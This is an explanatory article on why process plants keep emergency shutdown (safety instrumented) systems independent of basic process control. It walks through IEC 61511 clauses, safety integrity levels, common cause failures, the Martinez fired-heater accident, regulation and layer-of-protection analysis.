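# Keeping emergency shutdown systems independent of process control, including control by AI

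## What the control system and the shutdown system each do

Plants that refine oil, make chemicals or handle gas under pressure normally have two sets of instruments on the same equipment. The basic process control system (BPCS) keeps the plant in its normal operating range by holding temperatures, pressures and flows near the values operators have chosen. The safety instrumented system (SIS) acts only when a measurement crosses a set limit, and then brings the process to a safe state, usually by stopping it. IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires the SIS to be independent of the BPCS.

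Until the 1980s, shutdown logic ran on electromechanical relays. According to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, many engineers distrusted the programmable controllers that came next because software was harder to verify than wiring and easier to alter, and a fault could stay hidden until a rare operating condition exposed it. The general standard IEC 61508 appeared in 1998 in response, and IEC 61511 adapts it for people who own and build process plants. The same concerns arise when an AI system runs the process, but the reasoning about independence began with much simpler machines, and a fired heater can illustrate it.

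### A fired heater in a normal hour

A fired heater is a large steel casing with gas burners inside and rows of tubes around them. Liquid flows through the tubes, picks up heat and moves on to the next stage of the process. The flow also cools the tubes. If it drops below a certain minimum, the tubes overheat and weaken until they bulge and burst, and the liquid pours into the flames.

*Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes a November 2023 accident involving an eleven-burner heater in California. The heater's tubes normally ran at metal temperatures up to 780 °F (about 415 °C), and their design temperature was 1,120 °F. When too little liquid flowed through them, sensors on the tube metal read as high as 1,710 °F before one tube burst. It released more than 200,000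 pounds of renewable diesel, and the fire burned an operator over 80 percent of his body.

During normal operation, a flow sensor measures the incoming liquid, and the basic process control system (BPCS) opens or closes a control valve to keep the flow at its target. A second loop compares the outlet temperature with the temperature the next stage needs and adjusts the fuel gas. If the feed arrives a little cold, the outlet temperature dips and the BPCS gives the burners more gas. It makes small corrections like this all day, and operators change its targets when production requires it.

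### The same heater in an emergency

Suppose the feed pump stops. The flow collapses while the burners keep heating. This is a *demand*, an event that requires a safeguard to act. A flow sensor belonging to the SIS detects the drop. When the reading is below its limit, the *logic solver*, the part of the SIS that processes sensor readings and determines whether action is needed, cuts the power that holds the fuel valves open. The valves close and the main flames go out. The fuel valves are *final elements*, the devices that act on the process. The whole action is a *trip*, and the heater with its fuel shut off is in its *safe state*.

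Each such task, from sensor to valve, is a *safety instrumented function* (SIF), and a single SIS usually performs several. The SIS on the Martinez heater could trip on low flow or loss of flame, and it tripped on loss of flame about an hour and a half before the tube burst.

Under the guidance in IEC 61511-2 (IEC, 2003), designers set the limit outside the normal operating range but short of the dangerous value, allowing for instrument accuracy and the system's response time. They also specify how tightly and how quickly a valve must close. In some heating duties, cutting the flow below 10 percent within a minute is enough, while other hazards need tight shut-off in a few seconds.

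Springs typically close a heater's fuel valves when the valves lose power, so a cut cable causes a shutdown, or trip, rather than a hidden failure. Engineers call this fail-safe design. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, points out that it also causes more *spurious trips*, which are trips when there is no real danger. Some systems would be unsafe if everything simply switched off. A nuclear plant must keep its cooling water running, some chemical reactors have to finish a reaction before they can stop, and an aircraft must fly on to an airport.

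Stopping even a heater is expensive. Operators must purge the casing of unburnt gas and relight the burners in sequence. Meanwhile, the product may go off specification, or a reactor downstream may also need restarting. Ed Marszal of the safety consultancy Kenexis describes a common compromise. When flow drops, the BPCS first turns the fuel down to "minimum fire", a flame too small to damage the tubes, and the SIS trips the heater only after a delay. The delay is tolerable where the tubes take many minutes or hours to fail. The BPCS can therefore do protective work too, which is one reason the boundary between the two systems needs attention.

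### Measuring how reliable a trip is

An SIS may wait years between demands, and a valve that has seized open gives no sign of it until somebody tests it or needs it. The usual measure of reliability is therefore the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the average chance that a protection fails to act when a demand arrives. Its inverse is the *risk reduction factor*:

dangerous events per year = demands per year × PFD

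risk reduction factor = 1 / PFD

Lundteigen gives the example of a function with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005, which means it fails on average once in 200 demands and has a risk reduction factor of 200. If demands come once a year, the dangerous event happens on average once in 200 years. PFD suits functions that face no more than about one demand a year. For functions with more frequent demands, the standards use the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

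IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 group the permitted values into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A safety integrity level (SIL) is assigned to each safety instrumented function, not to the safety instrumented system as a whole. Process plants mostly use SIL 1 and SIL 2, and less often SIL 3. Railway signalling uses SIL 4 because it has few other protections behind it.

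A higher SIL requires a lower PFD and sets stricter rules for hardware architecture, software, procedures and tools. The rules are needed because the PFD calculation depends on failure data and assumptions about testing, and it does not cover every kind of failure. For example, component failure rates do not account for a programmer entering the wrong trip limit.

### The layers around a process

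The SIS is one of several layers of protection, which engineers often draw as an onion with the process at the centre. *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020) gives the example of a pressure vessel in which each layer acts at a different pressure. The BPCS holds the vessel at 3 bar. If control fails and the pressure climbs, an alarm sounds at 3.5 bar so that an operator can try to correct the problem. If the pressure keeps rising, the SIS trips at 3.75 bar and shuts off the supply. At 4 bar a relief valve opens mechanically, without electronics. The vessel's maximum allowable working pressure is 5 bar.

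The layers after that point limit the harm from a release that the earlier layers failed to prevent. Dikes and drains contain the spill, and gas detectors and water sprays deal with the cloud or the fire. The plant's emergency crew responds next, followed by the public fire service.

Most plants don't fit this picture neatly. An operator who answers an alarm usually reads it on a BPCS screen and acts through BPCS controls, so the operator's response and the BPCS are not fully independent layers, as Lundteigen observes. Not every layer helps against every hazard. The Martinez tube burst at about 620 pounds per square inch, well below its design pressure of 975, because heat had weakened the metal. A relief valve set to guard the design pressure would have stayed shut. Protection against an overheating tube depends much more on the alarm and the SIS.

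### Why plants keep control and shutdown apart

A process can go out of range because a pump fails, a valve closes downstream, or the basic process control system (BPCS) itself fails, in hardware or in software. The safety instrumented system (SIS) has to respond to BPCS failures too, so the same fault must not disable both systems.

If the BPCS and the SIS on a heater share one flow sensor and it starts to read high, the BPCS closes the feed valve to correct the apparent excess. The real flow falls towards zero. The SIS uses the same false reading, which indicates plenty of liquid in the tubes, so it leaves the fuel on. The sensor fault has both created the danger and disabled the protection against it. The risk reduction factor calculated for the trip doesn't apply here, because it assumed the SIS would be working when the demand occurred. IEC gives the equivalent example of a tank, where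 a level sensor that fails low makes the controller fill the tank and prevents the high-level trip from activating.

Shared valves have the same weakness. If one valve both regulates the fuel and shuts it off, its sticking open can overheat the tubes and prevent the trip. The guidance does not forbid sharing outright, but it warns that a shared sensor or valve will seldom meet the standard in practice, even at SIL 1.

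The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), written to help plant owners judge what they buy, lists this reason first and then gives four more. The other four are less dramatic, but they largely determine whether a safety instrumented system is still independent at the end of a service life that may last fifteen to thirty years.

- **Easier change.** Engineers alter a BPCS far more often than an SIS. With separate systems they can retune the heater's temperature control without reopening the shutdown logic. The freedom has a limit, since a careless change to the BPCS can still produce more demands on the SIS.
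- **Easier validation.** An assessor who has to confirm that low flow closes the fuel valves can examine a small system with its own documents and tests, and need not understand everything the BPCS does.
- **Access security.** Many people have good reason to adjust a BPCS, and few should be able to touch a trip limit. Combining the two means either restricting everyday engineering work or widening access to the shutdown logic. It also gives an intruder who reaches one a shorter path to the other.
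- **Less analysis.** Every shared part obliges somebody to work out what its failure would do to both systems. Parts that the systems do not share need no such study.

Separating control from shutdown suits the process industry, but it is not a universal rule of safety engineering. Lundteigen notes that in railway signalling and much machinery, a failure of normal operation can be dangerous immediately, leaving no time for a second system to step in. Engineers in those fields therefore build the control system itself to the standard of a safety system. When normal control of a heater fails, there is time for a second system to act, so a separate SIS is possible.

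### Independence, separation, redundancy and diversity

People often use these four words as if any one of them implied the rest, and designs go wrong on the confusion.

*Independence* means that the failure of one system does not make the failure of the other more likely. If the BPCS computer freezes with the fuel control valve wide open, the SIS still shuts off the gas, because it has its own sensor, logic solver and valves. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), which is identical to the first part of IEC 61511 as published in 2003, treats two failures A and B as dependent when P(A and B) differs from P(A) × P(B). If each failure has a probability of 0.01, the probability of both is 1 in 10,000 when they are independent and 1 in 100 when one always causes the other.

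*Physical separation* puts distance or a barrier between the equipment. Keeping the BPCS and SIS cabinets in different rooms helps prevent a fire, heat or flooding from destroying both, but they can still fail together if they share a power supply. IEC accepts that physical separation may be unnecessary if neither a BPCS failure nor work on the BPCS can dangerously affect the SIS.

*Redundancy* means having more than one device for the same job. A heater might have two shut-off valves in series in its fuel line, either of which can stop the gas, or three flow sensors, any two of which can shut the heater down. Redundancy is a good defence against random breakdowns but a much weaker one against a *common cause failure*, in which one cause disables several devices. For example, if three sensors take their pressure signal through the same small pipe, all three fail when that pipe plugs.

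*Diversity* means doing the same job in different ways. Buying the second sensor from another manufacturer provides a little diversity, though IEC doubts the value if both sensors connect to the process in the same way. Measuring a different quantity provides more. At Martinez, a valve left open let most of the diesel bypass the heater. The bypass began downstream of the SIS's flow meter, so the meter continued to show adequate flow. A second and third meter beside it would have given the same reading. Temperature sensors on the tube metal did detect the overheating, for close to an hour, but the plant had connected them only to alarms that called for troubleshooting. CSB found that the plant had set no tube-metal temperature at which staff had to shut the heater down.

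## What IEC 61511 requires

Most of the independence rules in IEC 61511 are in Part 1, clause 11.2, which governs the design of an SIS. Clause 9 also requires a check for causes that could disable several protection layers at once. IEC published the standard in 2003, revised it in 2016 and amended the revision in 2017. IEC charges for the text, but anyone can read the 2003 wording for free in the version India adopted, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1 (2003)* (2009). Ed Marszal of Kenexis, who sits on the committee that writes the standard, reads aloud and explains much of the 2016 wording in a podcast.

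Designers record how they meet many of these clauses in the *safety requirements specification* (SRS), which gives each SIF's trip limit, response time, SIL and safe state. The clauses on reset and manual shutdown apply "unless otherwise directed" by the SRS, so a plant can waive them in that document.

### Mixing control and safety functions

An SIS often performs non-safety functions as well. For example, when the logic solver on a heater closes the fuel valves, switches on the valves can detect whether they moved, and the logic solver can raise an alarm if they did not. Marszal notes that engineers commonly wire such switches into the SIS, although the alarm is not part of the SIF. Clause 11.2.2 permits this, but if any of the extra hardware or software could harm a SIF, in normal operation or during a fault, the designer must treat it as part of the SIS and build it to the highest SIL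 among the functions it can affect.

A designer can comply by showing that the extra functions do not interfere with the safety functions. In practice this means connecting their wires away from the safety wiring and keeping their logic on separate pages of the program. According to a note in the 2003 edition, independence is adequate when neither a failure of a non-safety function nor programming access to it can cause a dangerous failure of a SIF. Programming access is included because an engineer who opens the program to adjust an alarm could alter a trip by mistake. If the designer cannot show non-interference, the extra parts become safety equipment and must be tested and included in the calculations accordingly. The official guidance to the standard, also public in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2 (2003)* (2008), therefore advises keeping operational conveniences outside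 the SIS. Widening the SIS boundary makes it harder to show that everything inside meets the required PFD.

Clause 11.2.3 applies the same logic to functions that share equipment within the SIS. Almost every trip on a fired heater, for example, closes the same fuel valves. If the low air flow trip requires SIL 3 and the low fuel pressure trip only SIL 1, the shared valves must meet SIL 3.

Clause 11.2.4, the central rule on separating the SIS from the BPCS, also applies only under a condition, which is that the owner does not intend to qualify the BPCS to IEC 61511. An owner could in principle avoid the clause by building the whole control system as an SIS. Marszal sees virtually no reason to do so, because every set point change would then need formal approval and the plant would become impossible to run.

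For everyone else, the clause requires the two systems to be separate and independent, but only "to the extent that" the SIS keeps its safety integrity. Plants generally separate the sensors, final elements, logic solvers and wiring. For each of these, the designer must establish that neither a failure of the BPCS nor work on it can dangerously affect the SIS. Where that depends on people following a procedure, the designer must specify the procedure. In systems that use power to trip, a technician who disconnects the wrong cable disables the function without any sign, so the guidance suggests separate cables and junction boxes.

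Two notes to clause 11.2.4 allow the SIS and BPCS to exchange operating information, and allow the BPCS to use an SIS device if the designer can demonstrate that a BPCS failure will not compromise the safety functions. Most data travels from the SIS to the BPCS, where operators read it. Kenexis lists bypasses and resets as the two signals that routinely pass from the BPCS to the SIS. Signals in this direction are riskier, because a bypass sent in error disables a protection.

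Clause 11.3 contains a related rule about alarms. If the plant relies on an operator to respond when the SIS detects a fault in itself, for example by closing a valve, the alarm that alerts the operator counts as part of the SIS and must be independent of the BPCS. If the alarm only prompts a call to maintenance, it may run on the BPCS, but staff must test it and control changes to it as they do for the SIS.

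### Staying shut down

Clause 11.2.7 requires an SIS that has brought the process to a safe state to keep it there until someone initiates a reset, unless the SRS specifies otherwise. Without this rule, a faulty control loop that made the flow through a heater swing above and below the trip limit could cause the fuel valves to reopen each time the flow recovered. The BPCS would in effect be restarting a heater that the SIS had stopped, and gas would enter a hot casing that nobody had purged.

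The designer has to decide how each SIF will be reset, and the guidance normally expects an operator to do it manually. Some plants put an electronic reset switch on the control panel. Others fit the valve with a handle that someone has to latch by hand, which also brings a person to the equipment before it restarts.

### Manual shutdown

Clause 11.2.8 covers failure of the logic solver. The plant must provide manual means of operating the SIS final elements, such as an emergency stop button, and these must be independent of the logic solver unless the SRS directs otherwise.

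Marszal tells Kenexis listeners that he heard the reason in the mid-1990s from Vic Maggioli, a former DuPont engineer who chaired the American committee behind the standard's forerunner. In Maggioli's story, an upstairs toilet overflowed at a chemical plant in the 1980s and water dripped into the cabinet that held the logic solver. The water switched every output on, so the fail-safe shutdown valves kept receiving power and stayed open. Water also reached the control system, which began opening and closing valves on its own. Engineers ended the emergency by tearing wires out of the cabinet. Marszal warns that the story may be apocryphal and that it has grown in his retelling, so it is better evidence of what the committee feared than of what happened. The failure it describes is still serious, because a fail-safe design works only if the power goes off.

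Plants provide manual shutdown in several ways, and they differ in how independent they are:

- **A button on the BPCS screen.** It sends a message to the logic solver, which then trips the equipment. If the logic solver has frozen, nothing happens.
- **A physical button wired to the logic solver.** The wiring is more dependable than a screen, but the signal still passes through the logic solver.
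- **A switch between the logic solver and each final element.** Turning it cuts the power to one valve or motor directly. A second set of contacts tells the logic solver what has happened. This meets the clause fully and costs a great deal, especially where the control room is a mile or more from the process.
- **A knife switch on the main supply to all the outputs.** It costs a dollar or two and is independent, but it stops the whole plant at once, and somebody has to run to the cabinet to use it.

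Marszal accepts another solution for heaters. If the fuel shut-off valves fail to close, the operator can close the fuel control valve from the BPCS, and the SRS can record this as the manual means. This is independent of the logic solver, as the clause requires, but it doesn't help when the BPCS or the control valve caused the emergency. The 2003 guidance describes manual means that are independent of both the logic solver and the BPCS, which is the safer reading when control failures can cause the hazard. The guidance also allows an emergency stop to run through the logic solver when the shutdown must follow a sequence, if the team that assessed the hazards agrees.

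A manual shutdown button is useless for some equipment. A turbine that overspeeds can destroy itself in under a second, while plants generally want to give an operator ten to twenty minutes to respond. The clause doesn't require the designer to give such a reason for omitting the button. The designer only has to state in the SRS that a final element will have no manual shutdown, though Marszal advises writing the reason down.

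He also thinks the original worry has largely passed. A modern logic solver certified for SIL 3 checks its own outputs and shuts the plant down if they fail in the way Maggioli described. This protects well against a failed output card, but less well against a mistake in the trip program, such as a wrong limit, because self-checking hardware will carry out the wrong instruction. An operator with an independent switch can still act on other evidence that something is wrong.

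### When one device serves both systems

Clause 11.2.9 requires the designer to consider every aspect of independence and dependence between the SIS and the BPCS, and between the SIS and the other protection layers. Clause 11.2.10 covers the most dangerous case, a device whose failure upsets control and also defeats the trip, such as the heater's shared flow sensor. A designer may not use a device in this way "unless an analysis has been carried out" to confirm that the overall risk is acceptable.

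The guidance sorts shared equipment by what its failure would do. If the failure cannot create a demand, incomplete separation may be acceptable, provided the shared parts meet IEC 61511. If the failure can create a demand, the designer has to add two figures together:

overall hazard rate = dangerous failure rate of the shared parts + hazard rate from all other causes

The first term carries no reduction for the trip. When the shared device has no backup, the guidance tells the analyst to assume that the SIS did not respond. Only the remaining layers can then help:

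accidents per year from the shared device = its dangerous failures per year × PFD of the other independent layers

Suppose that a shared flow sensor fails dangerously once in 50 years and that the only other protection is an operator who responds to a tube-temperature alarm nine times out of ten. Sensor failures alone would then cause an accident once in 500 years on average. A company that tolerates such an accident at most once in 10,000 years could not accept the design, however good the logic solver and valves were.

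The calculated risk is lower if the shared device is one of several. A heater might have three SIS flow sensors, any two of which can trip it, with one also feeding the BPCS. If that sensor sticks at a normal reading, the SIS can still trip the heater, but only if both other sensors work. The analyst uses the reliability of this weakened SIS in the calculation. Marszal advises justifying any sharing under clause 11.2.10 numerically with a fault tree, a diagram that traces how combinations of component failures lead to an accident.

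Good diagnostics can also justify sharing a sensor or valve. They must detect enough of the dangerous failures and leave the SIS time to reach the safe state. With a shared valve, the designer must also make sure that a trip overrides the controller. Usually, the SIS operates a small solenoid valve at the actuator, which removes the power that moves the main valve, whatever the BPCS is commanding. This protects against a wrong command from the BPCS, but not against a main valve that has jammed open.

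### Looking for common causes across the layers

Two systems that share no devices can still fail together, so clause 9 requires an assessment that covers all the protection layers and the BPCS. The likelihood of common cause and dependent failures among them must be "sufficiently low" compared with the integrity the layers need to achieve. The assessment may be a reasoned judgement or a calculation. The 2016 edition removes that choice where clause 9.2.7 applies, which is one of the provisions for the highest levels of risk reduction. Kenexis places the assessment either during layer-of-protection analysis or in a review by a smaller group of instrument specialists soon afterwards.

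The assessors have to consider four factors:

- **Independence between the layers.** The guidance recommends a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through the ways each part can fail and trace the results. They are looking for any single event that would disable two layers, or the BPCS and one layer.
- **Diversity between the layers.** This is an aim that designers cannot always achieve. Controlling a vessel's pressure and tripping on high pressure both require a pressure measurement, and the market offers only so many suitable instruments.
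- **Physical separation.** The points where the BPCS and SIS instruments connect to the process should be as far apart as accuracy and response time allow.
- **Common causes.** Deposits that plug the SIS sensors may also plug the relief valve. Corrosion, a power supply, a software error or a mistake by one technician can each reach several layers. Marszal adds the example of one switch that bypasses several protections, which somebody can leave in the wrong position.

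These factors overlap, so a designer who checks each one separately may miss how they combine. For example, two sensors in different places meet the requirement for physical separation, but the same sticky liquid can plug both.

An assessor who finds a common cause can either change the design to remove it, which the guidance prefers, or include it in the risk calculation and check whether the result is still tolerable. The guidance warns that common cause failures may dominate the total at SIL 3 and above. It describes an SIS with three sensors, a triplicated logic solver and two valves, which has a risk reduction factor of about 3,300. Multiplying the factors of two such systems would give more than ten million. The guidance rejects that figure because both systems would use similar technology, follow the same specification and depend on the same maintenance staff. A simple relay system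 with a factor of about 130 would be a better choice for the second system because it has less in common with the first. The product is then about 430,000, which is still somewhat optimistic.

Each layer must also be able to prevent the same hazard in time. In an example from the guidance, a designer claims credit for both a SIL 2 trip on pressure and a SIL 1 trip on liquid level to protect a vessel from overpressure. The pressure may pass the vessel's limit before the level sensor reacts. If so, the level trip adds no protection, even if it is independent of the pressure trip.

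### Is the flexibility a weakness?

None of these clauses bans sharing outright. Clauses 11.2.2 and 11.2.4 allow it if the designer can show it does no harm, and clause 11.2.10 allows it even where it does some harm, if the remaining risk is acceptable. Marszal complains that the committee announces separation but immediately starts "backpedaling", and that the rule is further "watered down" later in the standard.

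IEC 61511 is flexible because it mostly sets a performance target and leaves the owner to choose equipment that reaches it. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017), a set of training slides, lists the advantages of such standards as flexibility, thorough coverage of risks, attention to testing and maintenance, and decisions that engineers have to justify with objective information. The disadvantages it lists are more work and the need for the owner to decide how much risk to tolerate.

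Some sharing also improves safety. If the SIS has its own flow sensor and sends a copy of the signal to the BPCS through an isolator, the BPCS can compare that signal with the one from its own sensor and reveal a fault in either. If the SIS has three sensors, the BPCS can use the middle reading for control, so that one bad instrument no longer upsets the process and places a demand on the SIS. A total ban on shared devices would rule out both arrangements.

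According to the 61508 Association (2023), integrated systems, in which the BPCS and SIS belong to one product family, are increasingly common, but few designs yet truly combine the two. Manufacturers keep the BPCS and SIS apart inside such products with separate processors, dedicated input and output modules, deliberately different hardware or software, and communication methods that detect corrupted safety messages on an ordinary network. A rule requiring separate boxes would forbid these products regardless of whether their internal barriers work.

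The complaint is strongest where the decision rests on judgement. The owner who saves money by sharing a device usually also commissions the analysis, and the company's own risk criteria determine what counts as "acceptable". Clause 11.2.4 gives no figure for how much separation is enough, and for most plants the common-cause assessment can be a matter of opinion. The rule is stricter than its wording suggests for shared sensors and valves whose failure creates a demand on the trip, because the analysis then gives the trip no credit for reducing risk. The standard is looser about things that are hard to quantify, such as shared networks, engineering tools and bypass switches.

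### From the first edition to the third

The manual shutdown rule first appeared in the American standard ISA 84 in 1996. IEC published the first edition of IEC 61511 in 2003 and left it unchanged until the second edition in February 2016. In August 2017, IEC issued a consolidated version (IEC, 2017) that combines the second edition with its first amendment.

The independence rules in clause 11.2 kept their numbers. Those in clause 9 moved up by one because IEC folded the special requirements for SIL 4 into clause 9.2, which can confuse anyone comparing an old assessment with a new one:

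| Subject | 2003 edition | 2016 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Special requirements for SIL 4 | 9.3 | 9.2.5 to 9.2.7 |
| BPCS as a protection layer | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Assessment of common cause failures | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Independence in SIS design | 11.2.2 to 11.2.10 | 11.2.2 to 11.2.10 |

Clause 11.2.4 of the 2016 edition requires designers to make the SIS separate and independent from the BPCS, whereas the 2003 edition required them to make the BPCS separate and independent from the SIS. The boundary is the same, but the newer wording places the duty on the designers of the safety system, who also have to prove compliance with the rest of the clause.

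*The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016) describes the other changes for the process industry, several of which bear on independence. The new edition limits how many BPCS functions may count as protection in the same accident scenario. It requires a security risk assessment of the SIS, a maximum time for any bypass, and other measures to keep the process safe during the bypass. It also requires periodic assessments during operation, whereas the first edition required one only before the hazardous material arrived.

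The second edition is looser in one respect, as it no longer requires each field device to have its own dedicated wiring to the logic solver. Derbyshire expects this to have a negligible effect because reliability calculations had never counted the wiring as a source of failure. That explains why the calculated probability of failure on demand will not change, but it is less reassuring about real cables, since a fault on a shared one can cut off several devices.

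A third edition of IEC 61511 is in preparation. Marszal said in July 2025 that it will remove the phrase "independent of the logic solver" from clause 11.2.8 and leave little more than a suggestion to consider a manual switch. He was speaking from memory, so the final wording may differ. IEC issued a bundle of all parts of the standard in June 2026 (IEC, 2026), but a bundle can contain existing editions, so this does not show that the revision is finished. The third edition of the parent standard, IEC 61508, should appear in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, and the same IEC subcommittee is responsible for both families. The second edition of IEC 61511 drew on the 2010 revision of IEC 61508, including its attention to cyber security, so the new IEC 61508 may well influence the new IEC 61511.

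Until then, a designer who wants to omit an independent manual shutdown has to record the decision in the SRS. Other standards may still require one. Marszal gives the example of US boilers, where National Fire Protection Association rules can require a hardwired switch whatever IEC decides.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

IEC is a private standards organisation and cannot compel plants to follow its standards. National bodies adopt the standards, and regulators then use them to judge whether an owner has met a much more general legal duty. According to the introduction to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, where a government has its own process safety requirements, those take precedence.

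In the United States, the International Society of Automation adopted the amended second edition as a national standard, ANSI/ISA-61511-1-2018 (ISA, 2018). The legal requirement comes from the process safety management rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), 29 CFR 1910.119, which obliges employers who handle listed hazardous chemicals above certain quantities to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". The rule does not name IEC 61511, but OSHA accepted the standard's 1996 American forerunner as such a practice in a letter of March 2000. An employer who ignores the current version would need to show that another recognised practice covers the same subject. For older equipment, the rule requires the employer to determine and document that it is designed, maintained, tested and operating safely. The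 earlier American adoption of IEC 61511 added a similar "grandfather clause" for existing systems.

Britain reaches much the same position through the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, which require operators of major hazard sites to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. The Health and Safety Executive judges those measures against good practice, which for an SIS includes BSI's *BS EN 61511-1:2017*, the British adoption of the second edition. Derbyshire reports that the regulator looks for evidence of the functional safety assessment that the standard requires before start-up. An operator can depart from the standard but must then persuade an inspector that the alternative is at least as safe.

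In the European Union, the Seveso III Directive (2012/18/EU) requires member states to impose a similar duty on operators, to take all necessary measures against major accidents. CENELEC's *EN 61511-2:2017* (2017), the European version of the standard's guidance, required national standards bodies to withdraw any conflicting standards by 21 April 2020. The deadline did not apply to plants, but the withdrawals left operators with one obvious benchmark.

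The American rule, the British regulations and the European directive do not require a plant to separate its BPCS from its SIS. A plant can also comply fully with IEC 61511 while sharing parts between the two. The owner's main legal risk comes from sharing a sensor, valve or controller without the analysis that clause 11.2.10 requires, because the owner then cannot cite a recognised practice when an inspector asks why the design is safe.

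## Deciding how much protection is needed with layer-of-protection analysis

Before engineers can design a SIF to IEC 61511, someone has to decide how reliable it must be. That depends on how often the plant will need the function and what other protection the plant has. The standard lets the owner choose the method, and many owners choose *layer-of-protection analysis* (LOPA). An analyst takes one cause of one accident, estimates how often the cause occurs, and lowers that estimate once for each protection that would act independently of the cause and of the other protections.

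Several chemical companies developed versions of LOPA in the 1990s. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published the first textbook in 2001, written principally by William Bridges and Art Dowell. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) recall in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that some of the originators wanted a defence against early safety standards. Those standards would have imposed a minimum SIL for a given consequence, with little regard for protections the plant already had. LOPA gives credit for such protections, so its results depend heavily on which ones the analyst accepts.

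### From a cause to a required PFD

LOPA normally follows a process hazard analysis, in which a team works through the plant's drawings and lists what could go wrong. The analyst takes a scenario from that list through five steps:

1. Fix one cause and one consequence. On the heater, the flow controller fails and closes the feed valve, and a tube bursts and kills someone.
2. Set the frequency at which the company will tolerate that consequence. *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training*, a set of slides from Kenexis, uses 0.00001 a year for one death and 0.000001 for several. The heater's target is therefore 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years.
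3. Estimate how often the cause occurs. The slides give 0.1 a year for the failure of a control loop, a pump or a compressor, and once a year for a human error in a daily task.
4. List everything that might stop the cause from leading to the accident, and test whether each item deserves credit.
5. Multiply the frequency of the cause by the PFD of each protection that passed, and compare the result with the target.

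accidents per year = frequency of the cause × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

If the result is too high, the analyst can turn the formula round to find what a SIF would have to achieve:

required PFD of the SIF = tolerable frequency / (frequency of the cause × PFDs of the other layers)

Suppose the heater's only other protection is an operator who responds to a tube-temperature alarm. The controller fails 0.1 times a year and the operator misses one event in ten (a PFD of 0.1), so 0.01 events a year reach the SIF. Dividing the target frequency of 0.00001 events a year by 0.01 gives a required PFD of 0.001 for the SIF.

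The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently and demands are rare compared with tests. Bridges and Dowell give the example of a layer with a PFD of 0.01 that technicians test once a year but that faces ten demands a year. The formula gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 failures to protect a year. But the layer breaks down only about 0.02 times a year, and with demands so frequent, one soon follows each breakdown. The better estimate is therefore 0.02 failures to protect a year, and a team that misses this may pay for protection it doesn't need.

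### Which protections count

A protection credited in the analysis is called an *independent protection layer* (IPL). It must work regardless of what caused the event or what happens to the other protections. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* requires at least that an IPL be effective, independent and auditable. Effective means that it prevents the consequence when it works as designed. Auditable means that staff can check periodically that it still achieves the PFD the analyst assumed.

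CCPS has a longer list of seven attributes: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. Functionality includes acting in time in every operating mode where the hazard can arise. Access security and management of change guard against someone altering or disabling the protection without a review.

A protection can qualify against one cause of an accident but not another. If an operator opens the wrong valve, the analysis cannot credit that same operator with noticing the mistake, and a cooling pump that runs on mains electricity offers no protection against a power cut. Where two protections share a weakness, Primatech advises crediting only one of them. The cautious choice is the one with the higher PFD, although an analyst may instead credit the one that has to act first.

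An alarm protects only if the operator responds correctly, so IEC guidance requires a written description of the response, enough time to carry it out, and operator training. The alarm's sensor must not belong to the SIS, or to a control loop whose failure would create the demand. The Kenexis slides allow about 20 minutes for the response. A tube-temperature alarm on the heater can meet these conditions, since it doesn't rely on the flow sensor. The alarms at Martinez called only for troubleshooting, so they would probably not have qualified.

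An analyst may credit the operator only once in a scenario. Bridges and colleagues apply this limit to the whole work group, because a second person on the same shift usually doesn't meet the independence requirement either.

Real studies often break these rules. After a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, storage companies sent LOPA studies to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of them, seven in detail. Many failed to show that their layers were independent, often because two layers appeared to use the same level instrument or controller. One company listed the failure of its automatic tank gauge as a cause of overfilling, then counted alarms that ran on the same gauge as protection. It also multiplied the risk by 0.2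 for staff training and by 0.5 for fire alarms and emergency procedures. Together these factors made the calculated risk ten times smaller, though neither represents a valid layer of protection against an overfill.

### How much credit the BPCS can have

In a layer-of-protection analysis, the basic process control system can be the cause of an accident, a protection against it, or both. IEC 61511 limits how reliable the analysis can assume the system to be in each role.

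When a BPCS failure is the cause being analyzed, and the BPCS does not conform to the standard, analysts may not assume a dangerous failure rate lower than 0.00001 per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the limit is about 0.09 failures a year, or one every 11 years. Most companies round it to 0.1 a year. The figure covers the sensor and valve as well as the controller, and the sensor and valve usually have no backup even when the processors do.

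The limit comes from the SIL table for functions that work continuously, where SIL 1 begins at 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour. As Marszal explains on the Kenexis podcast, a team that claims a lower failure rate for an ordinary control loop is claiming SIL 1 performance, and should design, test and maintain the loop to that standard.

Marszal says that this clause draws more complaints than any other, and he agrees that 0.1 a year is pessimistic for the hardware. At that rate, a small plant with 100 loops would have ten loop failures a year. He defends the figure mainly because people make mistakes with a BPCS that component failure data do not include. Engineers often change control loops without a formal review, and an operator can leave a loop in manual mode, where it will not respond to an upset.

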